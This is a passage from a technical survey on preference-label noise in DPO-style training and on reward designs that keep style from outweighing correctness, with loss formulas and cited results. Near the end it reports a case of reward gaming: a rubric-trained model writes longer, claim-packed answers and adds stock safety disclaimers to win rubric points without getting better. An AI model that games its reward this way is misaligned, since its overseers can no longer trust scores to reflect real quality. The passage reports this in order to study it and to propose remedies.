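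If labels flip at random with probability ε, the average of this loss over the noisy labels equals the ordinary DPO loss on the clean ones. Statisticians call such a loss unbiased. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, show that its push is

$$1 - p + \frac{\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ROPO*, take another approach. They worry that DPO pushes hardest on the pairs where the model most disagrees with the label, which may be the flipped ones. Their loss adds a term that eases off on those pairs:

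$$L_{\text{ROPO}} = \frac{4\alpha}{(1+\alpha)^2}\bigl(-\log p\bigr) + \frac{4\alpha^2}{(1+\alpha)^2}\,(1-p)$$

ROPO's setting α controls how much the training push weakens when the model favors the rejected response, and the researchers used 14 in their main experiments. At that value, the push peaks when the model gives the recorded winner a 46% chance and falls to a quarter of the peak as that chance approaches zero. ROPO also drops the pairs with the largest losses partway through training and generates new pairs for the same prompts.

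Liang and colleagues reversed 20% or 40% of the labels in three datasets and compared the methods, with GPT-4 as the judge. These are the win rates for Llama-2-7B on Reddit summaries, against the chosen summaries in the dataset:

| Method | No added flips | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 56.8% | 42.4% | 35.2% |
| cDPO | 52.2% | 47.4% | 43.0% |
| rDPO | 54.8% | 49.0% | 46.0% |
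| ROPO | 78.8% | 78.0% | 79.2% |

Both corrected losses declined less than DPO as noise increased, although they started slightly lower. ROPO barely changed. It was also 22 points ahead of DPO before the researchers flipped any labels, a lead they attribute to noise already in the data. ROPO's extra filtering and new training pairs may explain some of the lead, as may GPT-4's bias toward certain kinds of summaries. The differences were smaller in other tests. For Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback, DPO fell from 90.6% to 82.7% and ROPO from 91.1% to 87.7%.

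### Why a shared taste survives the correction

All three losses treat errors as random reversals of a true preference. In the length pairs, 70% of annotators chose the longer answer and 30% chose the shorter one. Both groups chose the answer they liked, so there is no error to remove. The table below shows what a model would learn with each loss if it fitted the same 1,000 pairs as well as it could.

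| Loss | Right answer beats an equally long wrong one | Longer of two right answers wins | Extra length at which a wrong answer draws level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bradley–Terry or DPO | 90% | 70% | 2.59 units |
| cDPO, ε = 5% | 86% | 68% | 2.41 units |
| rDPO, ε = 5% | 94% | 72% | 2.97 units |
| ROPO loss, α = 14 | 99% | 95% | 1.60 units |

Label smoothing weakens both preferences, especially the one for correctness. rDPO's unbiased loss strengthens both, correctness slightly more, but a wrong answer that is three units longer still scores higher than the correct one. If the team set ε to 10%, rDPO would treat every wrong choice in the correctness pairs as a labeling error and make the correctness weight as large as training allowed. It would also raise the longer answer's predicted win rate to 75%, so the preference for length remains at either setting.

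ROPO's loss trains a model to treat a 70% preference as nearly certain. Liang and colleagues prove that the term it adds to the DPO loss, used alone, would predict a 100% win for any answer that a majority prefers. This makes the term resistant to randomly flipped labels, because a flip rate below one half does not change which answer has the majority. They acknowledge that the ordinary DPO term gives softer probabilities, and suggest that keeping some of it could help avoid discrimination against minorities.

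The filter has a similar effect. Liang and colleagues recommend dropping the 20% of pairs with the largest losses. In the 1,000 pairs, those would be the 40 in which annotators chose a wrong answer and 160 of the 180 in which they chose the shorter of two right answers. The filter would remove every factual mistake, but the longer answer would win 95% of the remaining length pairs.

ROPO's replacement pairs can add more acceptable rejected answers. For each discarded pair, the method samples new answers from the model and labels them worse than the original ones without anyone judging them. It then keeps the new pair with the lowest loss, which is the one whose label the model already fits best, but this doesn't ensure that the rejected answer is bad. In an ablation on Mistral-7B, adding these pairs raised the win rate from 89.4% to 91.1% with no added label flips, and lowered it from 88.1%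 to 87.7% with 40% of labels flipped.

For a single pair with two acceptable answers, the losses differ mainly in how strongly they push the model toward the chosen answer and away from the rejected one. When the model favors neither answer, the strength of this push is 0.5 for ordinary DPO and about 1.0 for ROPO, which is close to ROPO's maximum. With an assumed flip rate of 30%, it is 0.2 for cDPO and 1.25 for rDPO. A developer who adopts rDPO or ROPO to protect the model from bad labels may therefore push an acceptable rejected answer down harder than ordinary DPO would.

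### The breakdown at a flip rate of one half

The unbiased loss divides by $1 - 2\varepsilon$, which is zero when half of the labels are flipped. The extra push, $\varepsilon/(1-2\varepsilon)$, grows quickly as the flip rate approaches that point:

| Flip rate | Extra push on every pair |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.125 |
| 30% | 0.75 |
| 40% | 2 |
| 45% | 4.5 |
| 49% | 24.5 |
| 50% | Undefined |

A better formula would not fix this. At a flip rate of one half, the recorded winner is random even if everyone prefers the same answer, so the labels contain no information about which answer that is. Im and Li prove that the trained model's expected error rate at this flip rate is exactly one half.

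Correcting for a 40% flip rate multiplies the random error in an estimated preference by five, so for a nearly even preference the team needs about 25 times as many labels to reach the same precision as without flips. An error in the assumed flip rate, ε, also matters more when the flip rate is high. If the right answer wins 90% of the correctness pairs and the team assumes a flip rate of 15%, the corrected win rate is 107%, which is impossible. In training, the gap between the two answers' scores would keep growing.

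When two answers are equally good, annotators with no preference split about evenly and often reverse their choices when asked again, so the pair can look as if it has a flip rate of one half. If a team treated those reversals as errors and used that rate in rDPO, it would put enormous weight on labels that carry no information about which answer is better. It should mark such pairs as ties or leave them out.

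### Dropping close pairs

The simplest remedy is to remove pairs whose answers seem similar in quality. Chen and colleagues quote the developers of Meta's Llama 3, who trained with DPO only on pairs in which annotators had called the chosen answer "better" or "significantly better". The developers of Alibaba's Qwen2 models sampled several answers and had a reward model pick the best and the worst.

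If both answers in a discarded pair were acceptable, DPO no longer pushes either one down because of that pair. Training on other pairs can still change how the model treats them. Chen and colleagues found that a translation model trained only on clear pairs usually put one translation's chance of winning a tied pair near 0% or 100%.

The benefit of dropping pairs also depends on why the labels are unreliable. Gao and colleagues used the true score gap to estimate confidence in each preference. When errors were concentrated in close pairs, keeping only pairs with at least 80% confidence improved results, even though it removed over half of the data. It did not help when labels were flipped at random, because the remaining pairs had the same flip rate. A 99% threshold removed so much data that results got worse.

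In practice, a team has to estimate the gaps with a reward model, which may have learned to value length. In the 1,000-pair example, that model gives a right answer a 90% chance of beating an equally long wrong one, and a 93% chance of beating another right answer that is three units shorter. A filter set at 91% would keep the pair of right answers as a clear preference and drop every correctness pair.

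Filtering by preference strength has a similar weakness, since guidelines such as those of HelpSteer2-Preference allow "much better" for readability alone.

### Keeping close pairs as ties

A tie loss uses the judgment that two answers are equally good. The version based on a 1967 model by Rao and Kupper introduces a threshold $a$, which the score gap $d = s(y_1) - s(y_2)$ has to clear before a win becomes likely:

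$$P(y_1 \text{ wins}) = \sigma(d - a)$$

$$P(\text{tie}) = (e^{2a} - 1)\,\sigma(d - a)\,\sigma(-d - a)$$

For a tied pair, training moves the gap between the two answers' scores towards zero, and makes no change if they are already equal. Two tied acceptable answers therefore keep roughly the same odds against each other as before training. Another version, based on a 1970 model by Davidson, uses a different formula for the chance of a tie but also moves tied answers' scores closer together.

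Chen and colleagues tested both versions on translation and summarisation. For each sentence, they generated 32 translations and scored them with an automatic quality metric. The best and worst translations formed a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores formed a tied pair. When they added the tied pairs to ordinary DPO with one translation marked as the winner, performance dropped. With either tie loss, performance was about the same as with DPO trained only on clear pairs, and the model stayed closer to its starting point.

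The tie losses also made the models better at recognising ties. With β at 0.1, a model trained with ordinary DPO on clear pairs identified 33.1% of tied pairs and 87.1% of clear ones under the Rao–Kupper rule. The version trained on ties identified 71.7% of tied pairs and 74.5% of clear ones.

Guo and colleagues also use the Rao–Kupper formula and treat answers with the same quality score as tied. They report that their method predicted preferences better than DPO in tests with Mistral-7B and Llama 3-8B. Their threshold of 0.5 gives two equal answers a 24% chance of a tie, while the threshold used by Chen and colleagues gives 50%. A team could set the threshold from the share of ties among pairs it knows are equally good.

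If the aim is to teach correctness, a team can record the 600 length pairs as ties because both answers passed the standard. The fitted length weight is then zero, so a wrong answer does not score higher for being longer. However, the model also does not learn the 70% preference for more detail, which the team would have to teach through a separate style score.

When both answers in a tied pair are wrong, the loss only evens out their scores, and the model may keep giving both. Teams should use acceptability verdicts to find these pairs, then either remove them or pair each wrong answer with an acceptable one.

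### Using preference strength

A team can keep every pair and make the weaker preferences count for less, for example by multiplying the loss on "slightly better" pairs by a small number. This can have less effect than expected. If the team multiplies the loss on length pairs by a quarter, the best-fitting length weight is still 0.85, because only those pairs provide evidence about length. Training reaches that value more slowly, so the result depends on when training stops.

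Softening the label changes the value itself. Suppose the team treats "slightly better" as a 60% chance that the winner is better, using the cDPO formula with ε set to 40% for those pairs only. If annotators called every length pair "slightly better" and every correctness pair "much better", the length weight would fall from 0.85 to 0.16 and the correctness weight would stay at 2.20. A wrong answer would have to be almost 14 units longer to score as high as a correct one. DPO would still favour the longer of two acceptable answers, but much less strongly.

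Another option is to require a larger score gap for stronger preferences. The loss becomes

$$-\log\sigma\bigl(s(y_c) - s(y_r) - m\bigr)$$

where the margin $m$ grows with the recorded strength. A slight preference has a margin near zero, so an acceptable rejected answer gets the ordinary DPO push. If an annotator has called a correct answer "much worse" because of its formatting, the margin increases the push. At equal scores, a margin of 1 raises it from 0.50 to 0.73. This method is safe for acceptable answers only if strength tracks correctness.

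### Relabelling with reward models or perplexity

A team without strength labels can estimate them. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF, changing only the order of the training data. For each pair, they averaged the ten models' score gaps between the chosen and rejected answers. In about 25% of pairs, the rejected answer scored higher on average.

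Some of these labels look like plain mistakes. When one user asked how to study efficiently for a test, the chosen answer was "That's a tough one" and the rejected answer gave a paragraph of sensible advice. The average gap for that pair was −5.86. In another pair, the user wanted help with an outdoor running routine, and both answers asked what kind of running or programme the user had in mind. The gap for that pair was 0.0027, and both replies seem acceptable as a next step.

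On a separate set of pairs, GPT-4 agreed with 16.4% of the original labels in the lowest-scoring group, 54.4% near zero and 95.6% in the highest-scoring group. Training a reward model only on the lowest-scoring fifth of the data reduced its accuracy, and training on the next fifth left it at about 50%. The researchers propose reversing the labels that seem wrong, softening the ambiguous ones and adding a margin that depends on preference strength. They report that these steps made later training more stable and improved the final model.

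Softening the labels suits the running example because it trains the model less strongly against an acceptable reply. Reversing them is riskier because ten models trained on the same data learn the same preferences, so their agreement is weak evidence about correctness. In the 1,000 pairs, they would reverse the 40 labels that favoured a wrong answer, but also the 180 that favoured a shorter right one. The longer answer would then be preferred in every length pair, and the model would learn a stronger preference for length than any group of annotators had expressed.

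Perplexity, which measures how unlikely a text is according to a language model, is another possible signal. Xu and colleagues cite a 2024 method by Kong and colleagues that uses it to correct noisy preferences. A label that favours a garbled answer over a fluent one may well be a mistake. But a rule that prefers low perplexity would also favour the more conventionally worded of two acceptable answers, and a fluent falsehood over an awkwardly worded truth. A team can use reward-model votes and perplexity to choose which pairs to check, and leave the decision to a verifier or a person.

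### Estimating a flip rate for each pair

A single flip rate for the whole dataset is unrealistic if annotators make more mistakes on long or difficult answers. Xu and colleagues estimate a separate rate $\varepsilon_x$ for each pair from its answer lengths, perplexity and score gap. Their loss, called FA-DPO, is

$$-\log\bigl((1-\varepsilon_x)\,p + \varepsilon_x(1-p)\bigr)$$

If the estimated rate is zero, the loss is the same as in ordinary DPO. At one half, the pair has no effect on training. Above one half, the loss favours the answer that annotators rejected. Unlike the rDPO loss, it does not grow without bound as the rate approaches one half.

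To test the method, the researchers flipped labels based on features of each pair and trained several models on the altered data. With 40% of UltraFeedback labels flipped, Llama-3.1-8B picked the originally chosen answer 78.9% of the time after FA-DPO and 65.0% after DPO. Its win rates, judged by GPT-4o, were 68.5% and 56.1%, respectively. With no added flips, Pythia-1B had a win rate of 66.9% after FA-DPO and 67.0% after DPO, so the method did not improve its answers when it was trained on the original labels.

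The simulated flips followed the kind of formula the method was built to estimate. Before adding them, the researchers also removed pairs with close quality scores, which are among the most likely to contain two acceptable answers. The results therefore show that the method can find systematic label errors, but not how it handles matters of taste.

The labels alone cannot distinguish taste from labeling error. A 70% win rate for longer answers fits both a true preference of 70% with no flipped labels and a unanimous preference with 30% of labels flipped. When both answers are acceptable, FA-DPO might apply the full DPO update, ignore the pair or reverse the update, depending on which explanation the model learns. Collecting repeat labels or running verifier checks on a sample would help narrow down which explanation is right.

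### Turning acceptable answers into demonstrations

A team can use supervised fine-tuning to train a model to imitate good answers, rather than teach it that one acceptable answer is worse than another. This raises the probability of each example without training the model against an alternative. If both answers in a pair are acceptable, both can be used as examples. Comparisons can still improve the examples. If an annotator says a correct answer lost because it was hard to follow, an editor can rewrite it more clearly and keep the facts.

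For the boiling-water question, the model would be trained on both "212 °F" and the longer answer about altitude as good replies. A team that wants mostly short answers could include the short one more often. With seven short answers for every three long ones, a model that imitated the examples perfectly would give the short answer 70% of the time. With the same 70% preference, DPO with β at 0.1 could train the model to give the short answer almost every time.

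Demonstrations do not show the model which answers to avoid. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, models trained on preferences beat the version trained only on demonstrations even when 45% of the preference labels were wrong. The comparison favoured the preference-trained models, because the reward model used to score it had also supplied the preferences. Still, a team would lose useful information if it discarded comparisons between right and wrong answers. It can use demonstrations for acceptable answers and preference training for pairs in which the rejected answer was wrong.

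### Choosing a method

The choice of method depends on what the team knows about its labels. If it knows nothing, it should audit a sample of the rejected answers before applying any correction, because every method in the table mishandles some acceptable answers when its assumption is wrong.

| What the team knows | Training choice | Effect on a pair with two acceptable answers | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
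| The rejected answer failed a reliable check | Ordinary DPO or a reward model | Such pairs are absent | The winner may also be wrong |
| Both answers passed, and the goal is correctness | Tie loss | Keeps their relative odds close to the starting point | The model learns no style preference |
| Both answers passed, and the goal includes style | Softened label, or a separate style score | Favours the preferred style mildly | With a single score, style can still outweigh correctness |
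| Both answers passed, and either would do | Use both as demonstrations | Raises the probability of both | The model does not learn what to avoid |
| Labels reverse at random, at a known rate well below half | rDPO, or cDPO for a gentler push | rDPO pushes the rejected answer down harder than DPO, and cDPO less hard | A shared taste survives |
| Errors depend on features such as length, and a checked sample confirms it | A flip estimate for each pair | Anything from a full push to a reversal | The model may mistake taste for error |
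| Reward models disagree with the label | Send the pair to a verifier or a person | Depends on the new verdict | Automatic relabelling can erase minority tastes |
| Annotators choose almost at random | Drop the pair, or record a tie if both answers passed | No direct push if dropped, and a pull towards equal scores if tied | Other pairs can still teach a bias between the two |

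## Scoring correctness and style separately in the reward

When a reward model gives a single score, an answer's length can offset its errors. Separate scores for correctness and style prevent this only if the rule that combines them does not let a high style score offset a low correctness score.

### Three answers and two scoring rules

One answer to the question about the boiling point of water is just "212 °F". A second gives the same figure with a clear explanation, which makes it three units longer. A third is as long and well written as the second, but gives 180 °F.

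The weights fitted to the 1,000 pairs were 2.20 for correctness and 0.85 for each unit of length. A weighted sum adds the contributions from correctness and length into one score. A correctness-first rule scores every correct answer above every wrong one and uses style only to order the answers within each group. Under this rule, correct answers in this example score between 0.95 and 1.05, and wrong ones score between −0.05 and 0.05.

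| Answer | Weighted sum | Difference from the average | Correctness first | Difference from the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and plain | 2.20 | −0.96 | 0.95 | +0.30 |
| Correct and polished | 4.74 | +1.58 | 1.05 | +0.40 |
| Wrong and polished | 2.54 | −0.62 | −0.05 | −0.70 |

Both rules put the correct, polished answer first, so a developer who picks the highest-scoring of the three gets a good answer under either rule. If the model writes only the other two, the weighted sum picks the wrong one.

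The weighted sum does harm in training even when all three answers are present. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm, has the model write several answers to the same request, then makes those that score above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. With the weighted sum, GRPO would penalize the plain correct answer more than the wrong one.

A wrong answer outscores a right one when its advantage in style is worth more than correctness:

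$$w_s\,\Delta_{\text{style}} > w_c$$

With these weights, that happens at about 2.6 units. A weighted sum is therefore safe if style can never contribute as much as correctness. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) describes such a reward from a reproduction of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. An answer gains 2 points if it matches the reference and loses 1.5 if it does not. It also gains 1 point for the right format or loses 1 for the wrong one. A correct answer in the wrong format therefore scores higher (1 point) than a wrong answer in the right format (−0.5).

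However, an answer that the program cannot parse gets −2 instead, and bad formatting can make a correct answer impossible to parse. That answer would then score −3 in total, below the well-formatted wrong one. The cap works only if the correctness score is independent of style.

*AutoRule* (2025) adds the share of written rules that a response satisfies, which is at most 1, to an ordinary reward model's score, which has no fixed range. If the reward model scores one response more than 1 point above another, that response gets the higher total even if it breaks every rule and the other breaks none.

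### A verifier first, then a preference score

Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Reinforcement*, built a correctness-first reward called HERO for mathematics problems. It needs problems with known answers, a rule-based verifier and a reward model:

1. The model writes several answers to a problem.
2. The verifier passes or fails each one.
3. Within each group, the reward model's scores are rescaled to a value $u$ from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest.
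4. The final score places $u$ inside a band that depends on the verifier's verdict:

$$\text{score} = \begin{cases} 1 - \beta + 2\beta u & \text{if the answer passes} \\ -\alpha + 2\alpha u & \text{if it fails} \end{cases}$$

The settings α and β control the width of the bands. Setting both to 0.05 gives the correctness-first scores in the table above, where the only wrong answer gets the lowest score in its band. A passing answer outscores a failing one as long as α + β is less than 1. HERO also gives more weight to problems on which the reward model's scores vary widely.

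*PRISM* (2026), a reasoning method unrelated to the conversation dataset of the same name, uses a similar rule. It scores solutions below 0.3 if the final answer is wrong and at 0.5 or above if it is right, so clean-looking steps cannot make up for a wrong answer.

Tao and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 2,000 problems with easily checked answers, then tested it on other problems:

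| Reward used in training | Score on easily checked problems | Score on hard-to-check problems |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 56.4 | 54.6 |
| Verifier only | 58.3 | 57.1 |
| HERO | 62.0 | 66.3 |

HERO's lead was smaller when the training problems were hard to check. It scored 56.5 on the hard-to-check tests, compared with 54.2 for training with the verifier alone and 53.7 for training with the reward model alone.

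All of these scores measure correct answers. The reward model was also built for mathematics, so it mostly added a second assessment of the reasoning. The experiment shows that the two signals can work together in training, but not that the trained model's style improved.

Many verifiers reject correct answers, and a correctness-first rule makes those mistakes harder to undo. Tao and colleagues tested verifiers on 750 answers to problems chosen for being hard to verify. Three rule-based checkers accepted almost no wrong answers, but they accepted only 10.1%, 38.6% and 68.4% of the correct ones. A reward model with a low passing score accepted 91.7% of the correct answers, but also 46.4% of the wrong ones.

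This may explain why HERO gained most from ranking the answers that failed. Using reward-model scores for failing answers and a flat reward for passing ones raised results from 59.4 to 61.4 on easily checked problems and from 62.2 to 68.4 on hard-to-check ones. Some of the failing answers were probably correct, and the reward model could score them above the other failing answers, though still below every answer that passed.

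False rejections can also teach a model an unintended style. One of the checkers had trouble when an answer gave a list and the reference gave a set. A model trained on its verdicts would learn to write answers in the form the checker recognises. *From Accuracy to Robustness* found that having a language model review the rejected answers helps a little. It raised the share of correct answers accepted by about 3 percentage points, while over 98% of accepted answers were still correct.

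Ranking failing answers by preference score can reinforce wrong answers. If every answer to a hard problem is wrong, the one with the highest score still gets an above-average reward, and training makes it more likely. If the reward model favours polish, the model being trained would learn to polish its wrong answers. A developer can avoid this by giving all failing answers the same score, or by ranking hedged wrong answers above confident ones, as Fein and colleagues propose.

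### A separate output for length

When no verifier exists, a developer can try to remove a known style feature from the reward model. *ODIN* (2024) does this for length, using ordinary preference pairs and each answer's token count.

The reward model has two outputs, a quality score $q$ and a length score $\ell$. Their sum has to predict which answer the annotator chose:

$$L_{\text{rank}} = -\log\sigma\bigl((q_c + \ell_c) - (q_r + \ell_r)\bigr)$$

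Another term makes the length score follow length and keeps the quality score from doing so, where ρ is the correlation across a batch of answers:

$$L_{\text{length}} = \bigl|\rho(q, \text{length})\bigr| - \rho(\ell, \text{length})$$

A third term discourages the two outputs from relying on the same internal features. After training the reward model, the developer discards $\ell$ and uses only $q$ to train the language model.

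ODIN reduced the overall rank correlation between score and length from 0.422 to 0.008, while accuracy at predicting the chosen answer fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. At similar answer lengths, language models trained with ODIN did better in GPT-4's comparisons than those trained with an ordinary reward model, and eight college students also favoured the ODIN models.

Within individual pairs, the quality score still favoured longer answers. When the rejected answer was longer, ODIN scored the chosen answer higher 45.4% of the time, up from 39.3% for the ordinary model but worse than guessing. When the chosen answer was longer, ODIN scored it higher 82.4% of the time. Annotators chose the longer answer in 66% of test pairs, so these figures imply that ODIN gave the longer answer the higher quality score in about 73% of pairs, compared with 78% for the ordinary model.

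A likely reason is that the correlation is computed across answers to many different requests, so it can be zero even if the longer of two answers to the same request usually scores higher. A developer could instead measure the correlation between the score gap and the length gap within each pair.

Forcing the correlation to zero can also go too far. Suppose half of all answers are right, and that 80% of right answers are long but only 20% of wrong ones are. A score that counted only correctness would be correlated with length, because right answers tend to be longer. If the score depends only on correctness and length, it can reach zero correlation only by subtracting 0.6 points for every long answer when correctness is worth 1:

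| Answer | Score for correctness alone | Score with zero correlation to length |
|---|---|---|
| Right and short | 1 | 1.0 |
| Right and long | 1 | 0.4 |
| Wrong and short | 0 | 0.0 |
| Wrong and long | 0 | −0.6 |

The adjusted score is higher for short answers than for equally correct long ones, even though the annotators may not have preferred short answers. Scoring pairs of correct answers with different lengths would reveal the problem.

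ODIN tested its method only on length, and the method needs a measurable version of whatever it removes. Oprea and Bâra took the opposite approach and added length and three other measurements to a reward model to predict labels better. Their formula gives each measurement its own weight, so a developer could set the weight for length to zero afterwards. But the model also reads the text and can still infer the answer's length from it.

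### Pairs altered on purpose

A developer can also create the comparisons that a dataset lacks, such as a short right answer against a long wrong one. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, used a language model to do this in a method called Crome:

1. Ask the language model which qualities make an answer to this request good, such as accuracy or relevance.
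2. Have it rewrite an answer to be better or worse on one of those qualities, changing as little else as possible. Label the better version as the winner.
3. Attach existing pairs of answers to an unrelated request, and label each pair a tie.
4. Keep the new pairs that an ordinary reward model gets wrong or is unsure about, and train on them together with the original data.

For the boiling-water question, step 2 could change the polished answer from 212 °F to 180 °F and keep it equally polished. Step 3 could pair the plain and polished answers with the question "How do I renew my passport?" Neither answers that question, so any difference in their scores would have to come from something like length or layout.

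If $d$ is the score gap between the two answers in a pair, the loss is

$$-\sum_{\text{winner and loser}} \log\sigma(d) \;-\; \frac{\lambda}{2} \sum_{\text{ties}} \bigl(\log\sigma(d) + \log\sigma(-d)\bigr)$$

The tie term is smallest when the two scores are equal. The researchers set λ to 1, which makes each tie count as half a vote for each answer.

On RewardBench, a public test of reward models, the best version of Crome was up to 5.4 points more accurate than RRM, an earlier method that also adds artificial comparisons. The largest gains were in safety and reasoning. But on a subset of difficult chat comparisons, Crome did worse than RRM in three of six setups.

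Srivastava and colleagues also used each reward model to pick the best of 32 answers. GPT-4 preferred Crome's pick in 45.5% of cases and RRM's in 22.0%, and called the rest ties. GPT-4 has its own style biases, so this comparison is weaker evidence that Crome removed such biases from the reward model.

Crome's lead over RRM depends on the language model that rewrites the answers. The lead was 5.3 points in one set-up with Gemini 2.0 Flash, but 2.6 points with the smaller Gemma-3-27B.

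Srivastava and colleagues tried making ties by paraphrasing an answer, but warn that a paraphrase can accidentally change its content. They preferred pairing answers with unrelated requests, partly because this requires no rewriting. But a reward model might then learn to ignore length only in irrelevant answers and still reward it in answers that address the question.

Ties also weaken a style preference without removing it, because the original pairs stay in the training data. Suppose a developer adds 600 ties to the 600 length pairs, each between two correct answers that differ by one unit of length. The longer answer then wins 60% of the combined votes instead of 70%, and the length weight falls from 0.85 to 0.41. A wrong answer now has to be 5.4 units longer to score as high as a correct one, up from 2.6.

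Crome separates the qualities that a language model lists as important from everything else. This may not match the distinction between correctness and style, since the list could include clarity. A developer who wants to score correctness alone has to restrict the list in step 1 to qualities such as accuracy.

### Written feedback turned into yes-or-no requirements

Annotators often explain in written comments what was good or bad about an answer. *RLBFF* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) turns such comments into requirements that an answer either meets or does not. It uses HelpSteer3-Feedback, an NVIDIA dataset with 40,821 samples and up to three written comments on each response.

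A language model read each comment and extracted principles, each with a verdict, such as "accuracy of information: yes" or "code readability: no", and the words that supported it. The researchers dropped principles that the comment didn't support and those that the response only partly met. They also required every annotator of a response to have mentioned a similar principle. This last filter accounted for most of the removals, reducing 1.2 million principles to about 100,000.

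They then trained a reward model to answer yes or no when given a request, a response and a principle. The reward is

$$\log P(\text{yes}) - \log P(\text{no})$$

A 90% chance of "yes" gives a reward of about 2.20, and a 50% chance gives zero. A developer can ask about accuracy and clarity separately, then combine the two scores with a rule that puts correctness first.

Wang and colleagues compared this model with a Bradley–Terry model trained on the same requests and responses. On RM-Bench, a test of reward models, their model scored 83.6% and the Bradley–Terry model scored 78.5%. The gap was widest on the hard part of the test, where the wrong answer has the more elaborate style (80.5% against 64.2%). On the easy part, where the right answer has the more elaborate style, their model did slightly worse (85.5% against 89.2%). Both differences would be expected from a model that relies less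 on style.

The researchers chose a suitable principle for each category of the test, which a developer may not be able to do for every request. When the researchers used "accuracy of information" throughout, the score on the hard part was still 79.6%, but on JudgeBench, another test, the lead over the Bradley–Terry model shrank from 7.4 points to 2.0.

A language model trained with the method scored 55.6% on the chat benchmark Arena Hard v2, compared with 47.5% when trained with the Bradley–Terry reward and 44.0% before either kind of training. The gain over Bradley–Terry may not come from the method alone, because the reward model behind the 55.6% score also reasoned before giving its verdict. This reasoning version was better on tests of correctness but worse at judging clarity and repetition, so a developer may want different judges for correctness and style.

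#### Rubrics and their weights

A rubric is a list of requirements for one request, often with weights. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had language models write 7 to 20 requirements per request, based on a reference answer. Another language model checked which ones a response met. One version of the reward is the weighted share:

$$\text{reward} = \frac{\text{total weight of the requirements met}}{\text{total weight of all requirements}}$$

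They gave essential requirements a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. Avoiding a known pitfall earned 0.9.

These weights can reproduce the problem with the three answers. Suppose the rubric for the boiling-water question has one essential requirement (gives 212 °F), one important one (explains the effect of altitude) and two optional ones (mentions Celsius, has a clear layout). The plain correct answer meets only the essential requirement and scores 1.0/2.3, or 43%. The polished wrong answer could meet the other three and score 57%.

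*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes this weakness, in which a response makes up for missing a critical requirement by meeting easier ones. It compares the usual summed score with rules that give credit for a group of requirements only if the response meets all of them. A developer could go further with a correctness-first rule, which gives no credit unless the response meets every essential requirement.

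Gunjal and colleagues got their best results from a version without fixed weights, in which a language model read the rubric and gave one overall score. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, this improved results by up to 31% over a judge that scored responses without a rubric. In a separate test, the trained model scored 23.9% when the judge had no rubric, 31.7% when it had a reference answer, and 35.9% when it had a rubric. Much of the gain therefore came from access to a good answer. HealthBench itself grades with rubrics, which may favour models trained on them.

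Poor rubrics can make language models worse at judging responses. *C2* (2026) tested how well two models picked the preferred response in a pair. High-quality rubrics raised their accuracy by 8.2 and 13.6 points, to 58.5% and 74.7%. Low-quality rubrics lowered it to 39.6% and 49.3%, no better than guessing.

#### Meeting the rubric without improving the answer

A model can also learn to satisfy a rubric without writing better answers. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes a case from Mahmoud and colleagues in which a judge with the rubric preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts, but judges without it preferred the original model's on 78.4%. About 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded the presence of specific content, so the trained model wrote longer answers with many claims.

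The rubric also gave some weight to safety advice, such as telling the user to consult a healthcare provider. A model can earn those points by adding a stock disclaimer to every answer, and it then learns to display caution whether or not the request calls for it.

Researchers have proposed several remedies. *MetaRubric* (2026) deletes the content that earned a point and checks whether the judge still awards the point. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random part of the rubric at each training step and tracks how far the judge's scores drift above those of a stronger judge. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs the rubric before training starts.

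When a requirement has an exact answer, a program can check it. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), a language model only extracts the answer from the response, without seeing the correct answer, and a program compares the two. An answer of 2/3 therefore passes when the rubric lists 4/6. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) cites work in which combining verifiers for closed questions with rubrics for open ones worked better than using either alone.

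#### Quality that nobody wrote down

Requirements can cover only what someone has put into words. In the study by Spangher and colleagues, written criteria left part of people's predictable preferences unexplained, even in software and mathematics. The filters in *RLBFF* probably widen this gap because they remove anything that only one annotator noticed and anything that a response only partly achieved, such as clarity in an explanation that starts well but becomes hard to follow.

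Overall scores worked well in *Rubrics as Rewards*, which is consistent with this objection because a judge that sees the whole response can consider qualities missing from the list. The result could also mean that the fixed weights were badly chosen. A developer can keep an ordinary preference score for qualities the list omits and apply it only to answers that meet the essential requirements. The preference score may still have biases, such as favoring longer answers, but they can no longer rank a wrong answer above a correct one.

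### Predicting a spread of scores

None of these rewards shows whether people would agree about an answer's style. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang and colleagues trained reward models that predict a spread of scores for each response instead of a single score.

In one version, the score of response A follows a normal distribution with mean $\mu_A$ and standard deviation $\sigma_A$, and so does the gap between two responses' scores, with its own mean and standard deviation. A gap between −0.5 and 0.5 counts as a tie, a gap from 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference, and a larger gap as a significant preference. Training adjusts the means and standard deviations of the scores until the predicted share of each label matches its share among the annotators' labels.

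Suppose response A has a mean score 1 point higher than B's in two different pairs. In one pair, each response has a standard deviation of 0.3, and in the other, 1.5. If the scores are independent, the model predicts:

| Standard deviation of each score | Prefer A | Tie | Prefer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 88% | 12% | Almost 0% |
| 1.5 | 59% | 17% | 24% |

A Bradley–Terry model with the same 1-point gap would predict a 73% win for A in both pairs.

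To flag disputed pairs, the researchers took the gap between the means and subtracted a multiple of the two standard deviations. A low result suggests a dispute. They again measured success with AUROC, the share of comparisons in which the model correctly ranks a disputed pair against an agreed one. With two disputed pairs and three agreed ones, there are six comparisons, so a model that gets four right has an AUROC of 4/6, or 0.67.

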